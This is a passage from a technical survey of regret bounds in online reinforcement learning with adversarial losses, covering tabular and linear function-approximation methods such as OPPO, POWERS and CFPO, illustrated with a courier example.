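### Profiles and downstream dependence

The model error is the difference between how the learner's policy performs in the real environment and in the estimated one. At a road in layer $h$, it depends on how far the estimated destinations shift the average of the learner's value function over layer $h+1$. The errors cancel if that value function is independent of the trips used to make the estimate. The learner's policy, unlike the comparator's, comes from the data, and its value function can depend on those trips in two ways.

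If the inner algorithm uses transition estimates from layer $h$ to choose actions in later layers, the values in those layers depend on the estimation errors that should cancel. The reduction therefore requires *downstream dependence*, meaning that the policy at each step may use transition estimates only from that step onwards. A backward pass has this property automatically, but O-REPS lacks it because its multipliers couple all the layers.

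The visit counts also make the visits to layer $h$ and the later values dependent. The counts depend on where the courier's earlier trips led, and they influence every policy because they determine when epochs end. Zhang, Chen, Lee and Du developed a technique for fixed losses, called *profiles*, that handles this dependence. A profile records, for every state-action pair, the largest power of two that its visit count has reached. The proof first fixes one possible history of profiles in advance. The visits to layer $h$ are then independent of the later values, and the errors cancel. A union bound makes the result hold for all possible histories at once, including the one that occurs.

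There are at most $(4SAK)^{SA\log_2 K+1}$ histories. For the courier, this number has more than 10,000 digits, but the bound depends only on its logarithm, which is about 205 for each of the 120 roads. In general, the logarithm is of order $SA$ times logarithmic factors.

This factor of $SA$ turns out to cost nothing extra. A simpler proof would bound the error at each road separately and add up the absolute values. If the variances of the remaining loss add up to $v_{\text{total}}$ over all pairs and each pair has $N$ visits, that sum can be as large as

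$$\sqrt{\frac{SA\, v_{\text{total}}}{N}}.$$

Using profiles also lets errors at different state-action pairs cancel. This removes the factor $SA$ under the square root, but the union bound restores it. The resulting bound is the same size, but it now holds for value functions that depend on the data. Combined with the law of total variance, it gives a model error over all episodes of order $H\sqrt{SAK} + H^2S^2A$, up to logarithmic factors.

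### The remaining gap

Together, the four terms give an expected regret of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A$$

up to logarithmic factors, against an oblivious adversary. As of late 2026 this has the best leading term for unknown dynamics with full information whenever $S$ exceeds $H$. It is still a factor of $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound.

This factor comes only from the online regret. An inner algorithm with regret of order $H\sqrt K$ under known dynamics would give $H\sqrt{SAK}$ after the restarts, which would settle the leading term. O-REPS has that regret but violates downstream dependence, while VOPO satisfies the condition but has regret of order $\sqrt{H^3K}$. The open problem is therefore now about known dynamics, where local updates with one shared learning rate appear unable to reach regret of order $H\sqrt K$. Schlisselberg and colleagues also suggest noise-based methods, which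 satisfy downstream dependence because they compute their policies by a backward pass. The best bound they cite for such a method under known dynamics is Wang and Dong's, of order $H^2\sqrt K$, so this approach would need a better analysis or a better algorithm.

For the courier's 10,000 days, the leading terms without constants and logarithms are as follows. The maximum possible loss is 100,000.

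| Method | Leading term | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| FPOP, original analysis | $HSA\sqrt K$ | 120,000 |
| UC-O-REPS, and FPOP with the refined analysis | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | 69,300 |
| APO-MVP | $\sqrt{H^6SAK}$ | 1,095,000 |
| Reduction with VOPO | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | 34,600 |
| Lower bound | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | 11,000 |

The figure of 34,600 understates the newest method's bound because it leaves out the additive term $H^3S^2A$, which is 4.8 million for the courier. That term alone exceeds the maximum possible loss until about 480,000 episodes, or 1,300 years of daily drives. By the same rough count, the bound for UC-O-REPS falls below the maximum after 4,800 days and stays smaller than the newest method's bound until about 190 million days. The additive term in the bound for APO-MVP is only $2H^2SA$, or 24,000, but its leading term is too large for the bound to be useful before 1.2 million days.

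For a small map, the 2019 guarantee is still the most useful one, and the later papers matter mainly for how regret grows in the long run. On large maps, the lower bound limits every algorithm. With a million junctions and three roads from each, no algorithm can guarantee much before on the order of three million days, because it may have to learn about each road separately. The wait can be shorter only if trips on one road also reveal something about others.

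## Large state spaces: linear mixture models of the transitions

The courier can learn about one road from trips on others if the same few causes lie behind all the diversions. Without some such link, the agent cannot realistically learn in a large state space, because it needs more episodes than there are state-action pairs. A warehouse that holds between 0 and 99 units of each of 20 products has $10^{40}$ possible stock levels, and it will almost never be in the same state twice.

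*Function approximation* replaces the table of transition probabilities or values with a formula that has $d$ adjustable numbers, where $d$ is much smaller than $S$. The aim is a regret bound with $d$ in place of $S$. This requires assuming that some setting of the $d$ numbers makes the formula correct for the environment.

### An early attempt with known dynamics

When the agent knows the dynamics, a large $S$ is mainly a computational problem. The regret bound for O-REPS depends on $S$ only through its logarithm, which is about 92 for the warehouse, but the algorithm must update a table with an entry for every state-action pair.

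*Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2019) compresses this table for a single run of $T$ steps without restarts, under the same mixing-time assumption as MDP-E. The algorithm approximates the long-run occupancy measure by a weighted sum of $d$ given distributions over state-action pairs, so it only has to choose $d$ weights. Such a sum usually violates the flow constraints, and checking every constraint would take time proportional to $S$, so the algorithm turns the constraints into a penalty and estimates its gradient from randomly sampled states and actions.

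The regret is of order $c\,\ln(SA)\sqrt{\tau T}$, up to a factor of $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. This was the first bound with a $\sqrt T$ rate for large MDPs with changing losses, but it has serious limits. The comparator is the best policy whose occupancy measure is exactly a weighted sum of the given distributions, so the guarantee is weak if these distributions represent only poor policies. The factor $c$ can also grow with $S$ and $A$. The computation per step does not depend on $S$, but the number of gradient updates the theorem requires grows so fast with $T$ that the last step of a 10,000-step run needs more than $10^{24}$ of them. The algorithm also has to know the transition probabilities.

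### Blending known simulators

Suppose the courier's district grows to a million junctions, and four traffic engineers have each built a simulator that gives the destination probabilities for all three million roads. None is right, but the true probabilities are a weighted average of the four, with fixed weights that the courier does not know. On one road, the simulators put the chance of reaching the usual destination at 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the true chance is 0.72. Since the same weights apply to every road, a trip on any road gives the courier evidence about the probabilities on all the others.

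This is an example of a *linear mixture MDP*. For every state $s$ in layer $h$,

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i(s' \mid s,a)\,\theta_{h,i} = \phi(s' \mid s,a) \cdot \theta_h,$$

where the agent knows the feature vector $\phi(s' \mid s,a)$ but not the weight vector $\theta_h$. In the example, $\phi_i$ is the probability given by simulator $i$. In general, features need not be probabilities, and the weights may differ from step to step. The model assumes nothing about the losses, which can still be any numbers between 0 and 1.

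A *linear MDP* instead multiplies known features of the state and action alone by unknown measures over next states. Neither model is a special case of the other. The terms are easy to confuse because Cai, Yang and colleagues call the mixture model a "linear MDP" in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (2019).

### OPPO: regression on next-state values

Cai, Yang and colleagues introduced OPPO (Optimistic PPO), which combines the local Hedge update with an estimate of $\theta_h$. To compute action-values, the agent needs the expected value of the next state, and in a linear mixture MDP this is also linear in the weights. For any function $V$ of the next state,

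$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \phi_V(s,a) \cdot \theta_h, \qquad \phi_V(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The vector $\phi_V(s,a)$ lists the simulators' forecasts of the remaining loss. If the courier expects a remaining loss of 2.6 from the road's usual destination and 6.6 after a diversion, the four forecasts are 3.0, 3.4, 4.6 and 5.8. The true expected loss is their blend, 3.72. After each trip the courier knows whether 2.6 or 6.6 applied, and over many trips can learn which blend of forecasts is right on average.

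Let $(s_j, a_j, s'_j)$ be the agent's transition at step $h$ of episode $j$, and let $\hat V_j$ be its estimated value function for that episode. OPPO fits the weights by regularized least squares:

$$\hat\theta_{k,h} = \arg\min_\theta \Big\{ \sum_{j<k} \big(\hat V_j(s'_j) - \phi_{\hat V_j}(s_j,a_j)\cdot\theta\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \Big\}.$$

This is *value-targeted regression*, which *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (2020) analyzes for fixed losses. The method fits the model only to the values the agent is computing, rather than to every detail of the transitions. In one specially chosen environment, it had low regret even though it left a major part of the environment unmodelled.

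Once the adversary has revealed $\ell_k$, OPPO works backwards through the layers and computes

$$\hat Q_k(s,a) = \ell_k(s,a) + \phi_{\hat V_k}(s,a)\cdot\hat\theta_{k,h} - b_k(s,a), \qquad \hat V_k(s) = \sum_a \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\hat Q_k(s,a),$$

clipping each $\hat Q_k$ to the range from 0 to the number of steps left. Each local copy of Hedge then uses $\hat Q_k$ as its loss.

If the dynamics were known and the losses were fixed, the agent would not need such gradual changes. It could always switch to the action with the lowest action-value and would find the best policy within $H$ episodes.

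### The confidence bonus

The bonus measures how little the past data reveal about the forecast at $(s,a)$:

$$b_k(s,a) = \beta \sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda_{k,h}^{-1}\, \phi}, \qquad \Lambda_{k,h} = \lambda I + \sum_{j<k} \phi_j \phi_j^\top,$$

where $\phi = \phi_{\hat V_k}(s,a)$ and $\phi_j = \phi_{\hat V_j}(s_j,a_j)$. If every feature vector had a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, the square root would equal $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, with $N$ the number of earlier vectors whose 1 was in the same place. The formula thus extends the idea of a visit count to directions in feature space. A road that the courier has never driven gets a small bonus if its forecasts resemble those of roads the courier has driven often.

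The multiplier $\beta$ is of order $H\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. The factor $H$ is the range of the values, and $\sqrt d$ accounts for errors in all $d$ weights at once. With high probability, this choice makes the bonus at least as large as the estimation error at every state and action.

With tables, estimates of this kind were a problem because the agent's value function depends on the same trips as the estimated transitions. Regression avoids this. The courier computes $\hat V_j$ in the evening of day $j$, using only that day's tolls, which the company fixed in the morning, and the trips of earlier days. Whether day $j$'s trip ends in a diversion does not affect $\hat V_j$, so the noise in each observation has mean zero given everything before it. The resulting estimate of $\theta_h$ can be used with any later value function. The argument also allows the losses to depend on the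 agent's earlier trips, so OPPO's guarantee, unlike that of APO-MVP, holds against an adaptive adversary.

### The split into optimization error and model error

Write $\iota_k$ for the amount by which the estimate $\hat Q_k$ falls short of a correct one-step calculation:

$$\iota_k(s,a) = \ell_k(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V_k(s') - \hat Q_k(s,a).$$

Applying the argument behind the value-difference identity to the estimated values gives

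$$R_K = \underbrace{\sum_{k,s} q^{\pi^*}(s) \sum_a \big(\pi_k(a \mid s) - \pi^*(a \mid s)\big)\hat Q_k(s,a)}_{\text{optimization error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k,s,a} \big(q^{\pi_k}(s,a) - q^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big)\,\iota_k(s,a)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

The optimization error is the regret of the local copies of Hedge on the estimated action-values. These estimates lie between 0 and $H$, so the error is of order $H^2\sqrt{K \ln A}$, as with known dynamics.

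The bonus makes $\iota_k$ nonnegative and at most $2b_k$. The comparator's part of the model error has a minus sign, so it can only reduce the regret. This matters because the agent cannot control how often the comparator visits poorly explored roads. The agent's part is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along its own route. Clipping negative estimates to 0 keeps $\iota_k$ nonnegative, because the clipped estimate is still no higher than the correct one-step calculation.

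That sum cannot grow fast, because each large bonus makes later ones smaller. Adding $\phi_k\phi_k^\top$ to $\Lambda_{k,h}$ multiplies its determinant by $1 + \phi_k^\top \Lambda_{k,h}^{-1}\phi_k$. The determinant of a $d \times d$ matrix built from $K$ bounded vectors is at most polynomial in $K$, with an exponent of $d$, so its logarithm is of order $d$ up to logarithmic factors. The squared uncertainties at one step of the episode therefore add up to order $d$ over all $K$ episodes, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the uncertainties themselves add up to order $\sqrt{dK}$. Multiplying by $H$ steps and by $\beta \approx H\sqrt d$ gives

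$$dH^2\sqrt K .$$

Cai and colleagues state the bound as $\sqrt{d^2H^3T}$, where $T = HK$ is the number of steps. It holds with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, if $\ln A$ is at most of order $d^2$. The 2020 analysis of value-targeted regression gives the same rate for fixed losses, so allowing the losses to change did not worsen the bound.

For the courier with four simulators, $dH^2\sqrt K$ is 40,000 over 10,000 days, compared with a maximum possible loss of 100,000. This expression does not depend on the number of junctions. Without the simulators, the expression for the lower bound on the same map, $H\sqrt{SAK}$, is about 1.7 million.

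The earlier algorithms remain preferable on small maps. An ordinary table of transition probabilities is a linear mixture with one feature for every combination of state, action and next state. For such a table, OPPO's bound is $S^2A\sqrt K$, where $S$ counts the states over all steps. This gives 480,000 for the original 40 junctions, compared with 69,300 for UC-O-REPS.

### POWERS: weighting observations by their variance

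OPPO sets its bonus as if each observed value could be off by as much as $H$. By the law of total variance, this is too cautious, because the variances of the next-state values average at most order $H$ per step, not $H^2$. He, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Near-optimal Policy Optimization Algorithms for Learning Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs*, use this to remove a factor of $\sqrt H$. Their algorithm, POWERS, keeps OPPO's policy update and changes the regression, which now divides each squared error by an estimate $\bar\sigma_j^2$ of that observation's variance:

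$$\hat\theta_{k,h} = \arg\min_\theta \Big\{ \sum_{j<k} \frac{\big(\hat V_j(s'_j) - \phi_{\hat V_j}(s_j,a_j)\cdot\theta\big)^2}{\bar\sigma_j^2} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \Big\}.$$

The agent does not know the variances, but the linear model helps again. The variance of $V$ at the next state is

$$\phi_{V^2}(s,a)\cdot\theta_h - \big(\phi_V(s,a)\cdot\theta_h\big)^2,$$

so a second regression, with squared values as targets, is enough to estimate it. POWERS adds a margin for the error in this estimate and never lets $\bar\sigma_j^2$ fall below $H^2/d$, so that no single observation can dominate the fit.

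After the weighting, the noise has variance at most 1, and the multiplier in the bonus falls from order $H\sqrt d$ to order $\sqrt d$. The bonuses along the agent's route then sum to at most order

$$\sqrt d \cdot \sqrt{\textstyle\sum \bar\sigma^2} \cdot \sqrt{Hd},$$

where the middle sum runs over all $HK$ steps. The true variances contribute order $H^2K$ to it, which gives $d\sqrt{H^3K}$. The law applies directly here, without a bonus like VOPO's, because the variances come from the learner's own route.

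The floor of $H^2/d$ adds a second term, and the policy update a third. In episodes, the full bound is of order

$$d\sqrt{H^3K} + H^2\sqrt{dK} + H^2\sqrt{K\ln A} + d^2H^3 + d^{5/2}H^{5/2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the largest when $d \ge H$, $d \ge \ln A$ and $K \ge d^3H^2$. The paper writes it as $dH\sqrt T$, with $T$ again counting steps.

### Why the rate cannot be lower

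He and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, for $d \ge 4$, $H \ge 3$ and $K \ge (d-1)^2H/2$. The rate comes from a chain of junctions. At each junction, the courier pays a toll of 1 and has a chance of about $1/H$ of escaping to a toll-free district for the rest of the day. An action is a list of $d-1$ plus or minus signs, and each step has its own hidden list of signs. Each sign in the action that matches the hidden list raises the chance of escape by $\Delta$, and each sign that doesn't match lowers it by $\Delta$.

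An event with probability $1/H$ has variance of about $1/H$, so finding one hidden sign takes on the order of $1/(H\Delta^2)$ episodes. If $\Delta$ is a small multiple of $1/\sqrt{HK}$, then $K$ episodes are too few, and the courier gets a constant share of the signs wrong. Each wrong sign costs about $\Delta H$ per episode, because an escape saves up to $H$ in tolls. With about $dH$ signs and $K$ episodes, the total is of order

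$$dH \cdot \Delta H \cdot K \approx d\sqrt{H^3K}.$$

The escape probabilities must stay positive, which requires $d\Delta$ to be smaller than about $1/H$. This holds when $K$ is larger than about $d^2H$, consistent with the condition in the theorem.

The losses in this chain never change, so for large $d$ and $K$ most of the regret comes from learning the transitions, and adversarial losses do not increase the order of the regret. Consistent with this, POWERS has the same leading rate as UCRL-VTR+, an algorithm for fixed losses.

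The conditions for a match are hard to meet, however. With four simulators and ten-step days, $d \ge H$ fails, so the second term is the largest, at 20,000. Without constants and logarithms, all five terms add up to about 69,000, more than OPPO's leading term of 40,000. With 20 simulators, the first two conditions hold, but $K \ge d^3H^2$ then requires at least 800,000 days.

He et al. ran a small experiment on a chain much like the one above, with $d = 5$, 20 steps and 16 actions. Over 1,000 episodes, POWERS had lower regret than OPPO, and both improved with time. However, He et al. chose the bonus multipliers by searching for the values that worked best. The reward function was also the same in every episode, so the result supports the new regression but does not test the algorithms against changing losses.

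Because the upper and lower bounds match, later work could not improve the leading rate under these conditions and turned to harder versions of the problem. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, add a constraint, such as a limit on the courier's expected fuel use. Their variant of POWERS keeps both the regret and the total constraint violation at order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$. If $\gamma$ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint, these bounds require $d$ to be at least of order $H^{7/2}/\gamma^2$, which is more than 3,000 simulators for ten-step days and a margin of 1.

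### A bound that hardly depends on the horizon

The lower bound relies on a separate weight vector for each step. If the same weights apply at every step, each episode supplies $H$ observations of one vector, and the regret can be lower. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Horizon-free Reinforcement Learning in Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs*, study this case with losses of at most $1/H$ per step, so that a whole episode costs at most 1. Their algorithm, HF-O²PS, has regret of order

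$$\big(d + \log(S^2A)\big)\sqrt K + d^2$$

up to factors logarithmic in $H$ and $K$. The bound is called *horizon-free* because it contains no power of $H$. For losses between 0 and 1, everything is $H$ times as large, which gives $Hd\sqrt K + Hd^2$ plus a term of $H\log(S^2A)\sqrt K$. The leading term is smaller than that of POWERS by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

HF-O²PS updates tables $q(s,a,s')$, as UC-O-REPS does, because running Hedge at every state counts the same loss at many states, a problem that shared weights alone would not fix. For each state-action pair, the transition probabilities that a table implies must come from some weight vector in the current confidence set. Different pairs may use different vectors, which keeps the set of allowed tables convex.

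HF-O²PS also refines the variance estimates. The error in estimating the variance of $V$ depends on the variance of $V^2$, which depends on that of $V^4$, and so on. The algorithm runs a separate regression for each of these powers, about $\log_2(4HK)$ in all, and uses a crude bound for the last.

Ji and colleagues show that the logarithm of $S$ is unavoidable even with known dynamics. They also prove a lower bound of order $d\sqrt K$, so the linear dependence on $d$ is unavoidable too. For the courier with a million junctions, $\ln(S^2A)$ is about 29 and contributes more to the bound than the four simulators do. Ignoring constants, the rescaled bound is about 33,000.

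| Algorithm | Published bound | In episodes, with losses up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OPPO | $\sqrt{d^2H^3T}$, $T$ in steps | $dH^2\sqrt K$ |
| POWERS, for large $d$ and $K$ | $dH\sqrt T$, $T$ in steps | $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ |
| HF-O²PS, same weights at every step | $(d + \log(S^2A))\sqrt K + d^2$, losses up to $1/H$ | $H(d + \log(S^2A))\sqrt K + Hd^2$ |

HF-O²PS is impractical for the large state spaces that motivate the linear model. Its tables can have $S^2A$ entries for each step, or three trillion for a million junctions. In *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs*, Li, Zhao and Zhou (2024) combine the same two ingredients to compete with changing policies, and they name this inefficiency as the approach's main drawback.

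### When no blend is right

All these guarantees assume that some weight vector reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. Suppose even the best blend is slightly wrong, with absolute errors that add up to 0.02 on each road. A courier who knew this blend from the start could misjudge a policy's expected toll by up to 0.45 a day, and could therefore choose a policy that is 0.9 a day worse than the best. The extra toll could reach 9,000 over 10,000 days, and it grows in proportion to $K$ instead of $\sqrt K$.

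An agent that has to learn the blend may also never correct some of its errors. Regression fits the roads that the agent uses most, and the bonus shrinks on every road with similar forecasts, including roads the agent has never used. If the fitted blend overestimates the loss on one of these unused roads, the agent has no reason to try it. Changing losses make this worse, because an adversary that knows where the model is wrong can set the losses so that the errors are always in the same direction.

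*On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version of value-targeted regression whose confidence set allows for a bounded model error. In each episode, the method selects the model with the best optimal value, which requires the agent to know the losses in advance. The method therefore does not directly apply when the adversary reveals the losses only after the episode.

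### Summing features over next states

Even with a correct model, the vector $\phi_V(s,a)$ is hard to compute, because it is a sum over all possible next states and OPPO and POWERS need it at every step of every episode. Sampling from the simulators does not solve this by itself. To value one sampled junction, the courier must evaluate its three roads, and each evaluation requires new samples from the next layer. With 100 samples from each of four simulators for each road, every junction leads to 1,200 others, and nine layers give about $5 \times 10^{27}$ junctions.

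He and colleagues avoid the recursion by considering features that factorize:

$$\phi_i(s' \mid s,a) = \psi_i(s')\,\mu_i(s,a).$$

The sum over next states then reduces to the $d$ numbers $\sum_{s'}\psi_i(s')V(s')$, which are the same for every road in a layer. The agent can compute and store them once for each step of each episode. The paper assumes an oracle that returns these sums and suggests approximating them by random sampling.

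With the stored sums, the agent can compute its policy at a junction when it gets there by adding up the action-values from all earlier episodes. Over the whole run this takes time of order $d^3HK^2A$, compared with $SAK$ for updating every junction each evening. For the courier, the on-demand method is faster only on maps with more than about 6.4 million junctions.

Factorization is a strong restriction. A complete simulator's probabilities add up to 1 on every road, so $\mu_i(s,a)$ must be the same for all roads in a layer, and the simulator would predict the same mix of destinations whichever road the courier took. Useful factorized features therefore cannot be complete simulators. A factorized model is also a linear MDP, with $\mu$ as its features and $\theta_{h,i}\psi_i$ as its unknown measures. In a linear MDP, the agent can regress next-state values directly on features of the state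 and action, without summing over next states. But Yu and colleagues note that the analysis must then control the estimation error for every value function the algorithm might produce.

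## Large state spaces: linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, the courier knows the mixing weights and must learn the distributions they combine, whereas in a linear mixture MDP the courier has four complete simulators and must learn the weights. Suppose each road feeds into one of four trunk roads with known probabilities, and each trunk road takes drivers to the junctions of the next layer with unknown probabilities. If a road feeds into trunk road 1 with probability 0.7 and trunk road 2 with probability 0.3, its chance of leading to any given junction is 0.7 times that of trunk road 1 plus 0.3 times that of trunk road 2.

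In general, for every state $s$ in layer $h$,

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\psi_h(s'), \qquad \ell_k(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_{k,h}.$$

The agent knows the feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, which has $d$ entries and length at most 1. The vectors $\psi_h(s')$ are unknown but never change, while the adversary picks new loss vectors $\theta_{k,h}$ for every episode. Under full information, the agent sees these loss vectors afterwards. The features need not be probabilities, and some papers drop the condition on the losses.

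The model is restrictive because it requires the three million roads in the large district to share only four mixes of destinations per step, and two roads with the same features to lead to the same places wherever they start. An ordinary tabular MDP also fits the model, but it needs a separate feature for every state-action pair in a layer.

The benefit is that the action-values of every policy are linear in the features. Substituting the two formulas into the definition of $Q_k^\pi$ gives

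$$Q_k^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot w, \qquad w = \theta_{k,h} + \sum_{s'}\psi_h(s')\,V_k^\pi(s').$$

For example, suppose the expected loss from the next junction onwards is 3 after trunk road 1 and 5 after trunk road 2, and their toll rates are 0.2 and 0.6. The road above then has a toll of 0.32 and an expected remaining loss of 3.6, so its action-value is 3.92. The action-value is linear however complicated the policy is, because the policy affects $w$ only through the values in the next layer. If the losses are not linear, the action-value is the known loss $\ell_k(s,a)$ plus a linear function.

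With a million junctions, $\psi_h$ has four million entries, far too many to learn from 10,000 trips, but the courier needs only the four entries of $w$ at each step.

### Why old trips are unreliable evidence

The courier can estimate the unknown part of $w$ by regressing next-state values on features:

$$\hat w_{k,h} = \arg\min_w \Big\{\sum_{j<k}\big(\hat V_k(s'_j) - \phi(s_j,a_j)\cdot w\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

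This regression resembles OPPO's but uses different targets. OPPO can keep each trip paired with the value function from the day of that trip, because the same unknown weights apply to every value function. In a linear MDP, the solution $w$ depends on the value function, so the courier must revalue every old trip with today's $\hat V_k$, which already depends on where those trips ended.

For example, suppose there are a million junctions and a function is 0 at every junction where a past trip ended and 10 everywhere else. Every target in the courier's data is then 0, so the regression predicts a remaining loss of 0 for every road, even though the true expectation is close to 10 if each road can lead almost anywhere.

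No sensible algorithm would produce that function on purpose. To rule out milder versions of the same error, proofs show that the regression is accurate for every value function the algorithm could produce. In Sherman, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, the bound takes the following form. If the functions are between $-C$ and $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error at $(s,a)$ is at most

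$$4C\sqrt{2d\ln K + \ln(N/\delta)}\;u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi_j\phi_j^\top$ over past trips, as in OPPO. The *covering number* $N$ is the size of the smallest collection of functions that has a member within $1/K$ of every possible value function. If $n$ adjustable numbers describe the value functions, $\ln N$ is of order $n$, up to logarithmic factors.

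With fixed losses, the agent takes the best action under its current estimate, which consists of one vector $w$ and one $d \times d$ matrix for the bonus, so $n$ is of order $d^2$. The bonus multiplier is then of order $Hd$. Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan introduced this argument in 2020.

Adversarial losses call for a gradual policy such as Hedge, with

$$\pi_k(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{i<k}\hat Q_i(s,a)\Big).$$

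Because the estimates $\hat Q_i$ are clipped to the range from 0 to $H$, their sum is not a linear function with one vector of weights, as it would be without clipping. With a single feature $x$, for example, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,x-0.5)$ add up to a function with bends at 0 and 0.5. After $k$ episodes the sum can have $k$ bends, so the number of parameters needed to describe it grows with $k$. The bonus multiplier then reaches order $Hd\sqrt K$, and the regret bound becomes $d^{3/2}H^2K$, which exceeds the largest possible loss.

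### Why the agent cannot simply stop clipping

Cassel and Rosenberg (2024), in *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization*, explain why this problem does not arise in tabular MDPs. There the estimated transition probabilities are observed frequencies, so they form a probability distribution and the agent does not need clipping. In a linear MDP, regression can produce estimated probabilities that are negative or greater than 1.

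Suppose trunk road 1 always leads to junction X and trunk road 2 always leads to junction Y. The courier has often driven one road that feeds only into trunk road 1 and another that feeds into either trunk road with probability one half each. By chance, 40% of the trips on the mixed road ended at X instead of 50%. With little regularization, the fit gives trunk road 2 an estimated probability of $2 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.2$ of reaching X and 1.2 of reaching Y, and the absolute values of these estimates add up to 1.4. If the same errors occurred at all nine moves between layers, they could magnify the estimated values by a factor of $1.4^9$, or about 21.

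Bonuses make this problem worse, since a bonus on an unexplored road can be of order $dH$ at every step. The agent must bound its estimates in a way that keeps the sum over episodes simple.

### Updating in batches

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, Zhong and Zhang (2023) present OPPO+, which keeps the clipping but divides the $K$ episodes into batches of $B$ and updates the policy only at the start of each batch. The policy then depends on at most $K/B$ past estimates, and the bonus multiplier falls to order $Hd\sqrt{K/B}$.

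OPPO+ updates its policy rarely, so it uses the average loss function over the whole preceding batch. If the courier looked only at the toll list from the first day of each batch, the company could set all tolls to 0 on those days and charge anything on the others. The average from one batch first affects the policy two batches later, but consecutive policies differ little, so this delay adds at most about $\eta H^3K$ to the regret.

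The batch size controls a trade-off. Hedge now gets only $K/B$ rounds, each of which counts $B$ times, so its regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{BK\ln A}$. The bonuses along the agent's route add up to order $d^{3/2}H^2K/\sqrt B$. Choosing $B = \sqrt{d^3K}$ balances the two, and with high probability the regret is of order

$$d^{3/4}H^2K^{3/4} + d^{5/2}H^2\sqrt K,$$

up to logarithmic factors, provided that $K \ge d^3$. The last term covers batches in which the agent learns so much that the bonuses from the start of the batch are badly out of date. At most about $d\log K$ batches per step are like this.

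With four trunk roads, the courier would keep each policy for 800 days and change it about a dozen times in 10,000 days.

OPPO+ does not need linear losses, because the agent adds the revealed loss function to a regression estimate of the expected future losses, but its regret bound has an exponent of 3/4 instead of 1/2. Zhong and Zhang also allow adaptive adversaries, whose losses can depend on earlier trips, but their parameter count covers only the regression weights and the bonus matrix. That is enough if the adversary fixes the losses in advance. If the losses react to the trips, the value functions also depend on the data through the losses, and a cover of all possible loss tables would bring the number of state-action pairs back into the bound.

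### Exploring before learning

Sherman and colleagues obtained the first $\sqrt K$ bound for linear MDPs with changing losses and full information. They observe that clipping matters only where the agent has little data. If $u(s,a)$ is at most $1/(2\beta H)$, where $\beta$ is the bonus multiplier, then one regression step adds an error of at most order $1/H$. Over $H$ steps the errors add up to a constant, so the estimates stay below $2H$ without clipping.

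The algorithm therefore begins with a *warm-up* phase in which it ignores the losses and explores. The warm-up runs a separate exploration procedure for each step $h$ and continues until the agent has enough data on nearly every state that any policy can reach. A state counts as known if $u$ is below the threshold for all of its actions. With high probability, no policy reaches an unknown state at step $h$ with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

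After the warm-up, the agent runs Hedge in every state with optimistic estimates and sets the estimates in unknown states to zero. Zeroing is cruder than clipping, but it makes the estimates much easier to sum because the set of unknown states is the same in every episode. The sum of all past estimates is zero on that set and a single linear function plus bonuses elsewhere. The bonus matrix changes only when its determinant has doubled, which happens on the order of $d$ times for each step of the episode, up to logarithmic factors.

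The published bound is

$$d^2H^{7/2}\sqrt{K\log A}\,\log^4(dHK/\delta),$$

with probability at least $1-4\delta$. It assumes linear losses, an oblivious adversary and $K \ge H^5d^4\log^8(dHK/\delta)$. For the courier, this last condition requires more than 25 million days even without the logarithm.

The power of $H$ seems slightly too low. The warm-up takes on the order of $d^4H^5/\varepsilon$ episodes, and the final step of the proof adds this number to the regret as if the loss in each episode were at most 1, when it can be as large as $H$. With the missing factor, the warm-up contributes $d^4H^6/\varepsilon$, and neglecting the unknown states contributes $\varepsilon H^2K$. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ then gives $d^2H^4\sqrt K$ up to logarithms, so the rate in $K$ does not change.

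In either version the warm-up dominates the bound. The later phase contributes only order $d^2H^2\sqrt K$ through the bonuses.

### Shrinking the features of unfamiliar roads

Cassel and Rosenberg removed the warm-up. Their algorithm, CFPO (Contracted Features Policy Optimization), starts a new epoch whenever the determinant of $\Lambda$ for some step has doubled. At the start of each epoch it multiplies every feature vector by a coefficient

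$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\beta_w u(s,a) - \ln K\big)},$$

where $\beta_w$ is of order $Hd$ up to logarithms. With $K = 10{,}000$, the coefficient is 0.9999 when there is no uncertainty, 0.985 when $\beta_w u = 5$, one half when $\beta_w u = 9.2$, and 0.003 when $\beta_w u = 15$. Well-explored roads keep their features almost unchanged, and the features of unfamiliar roads shrink towards zero.

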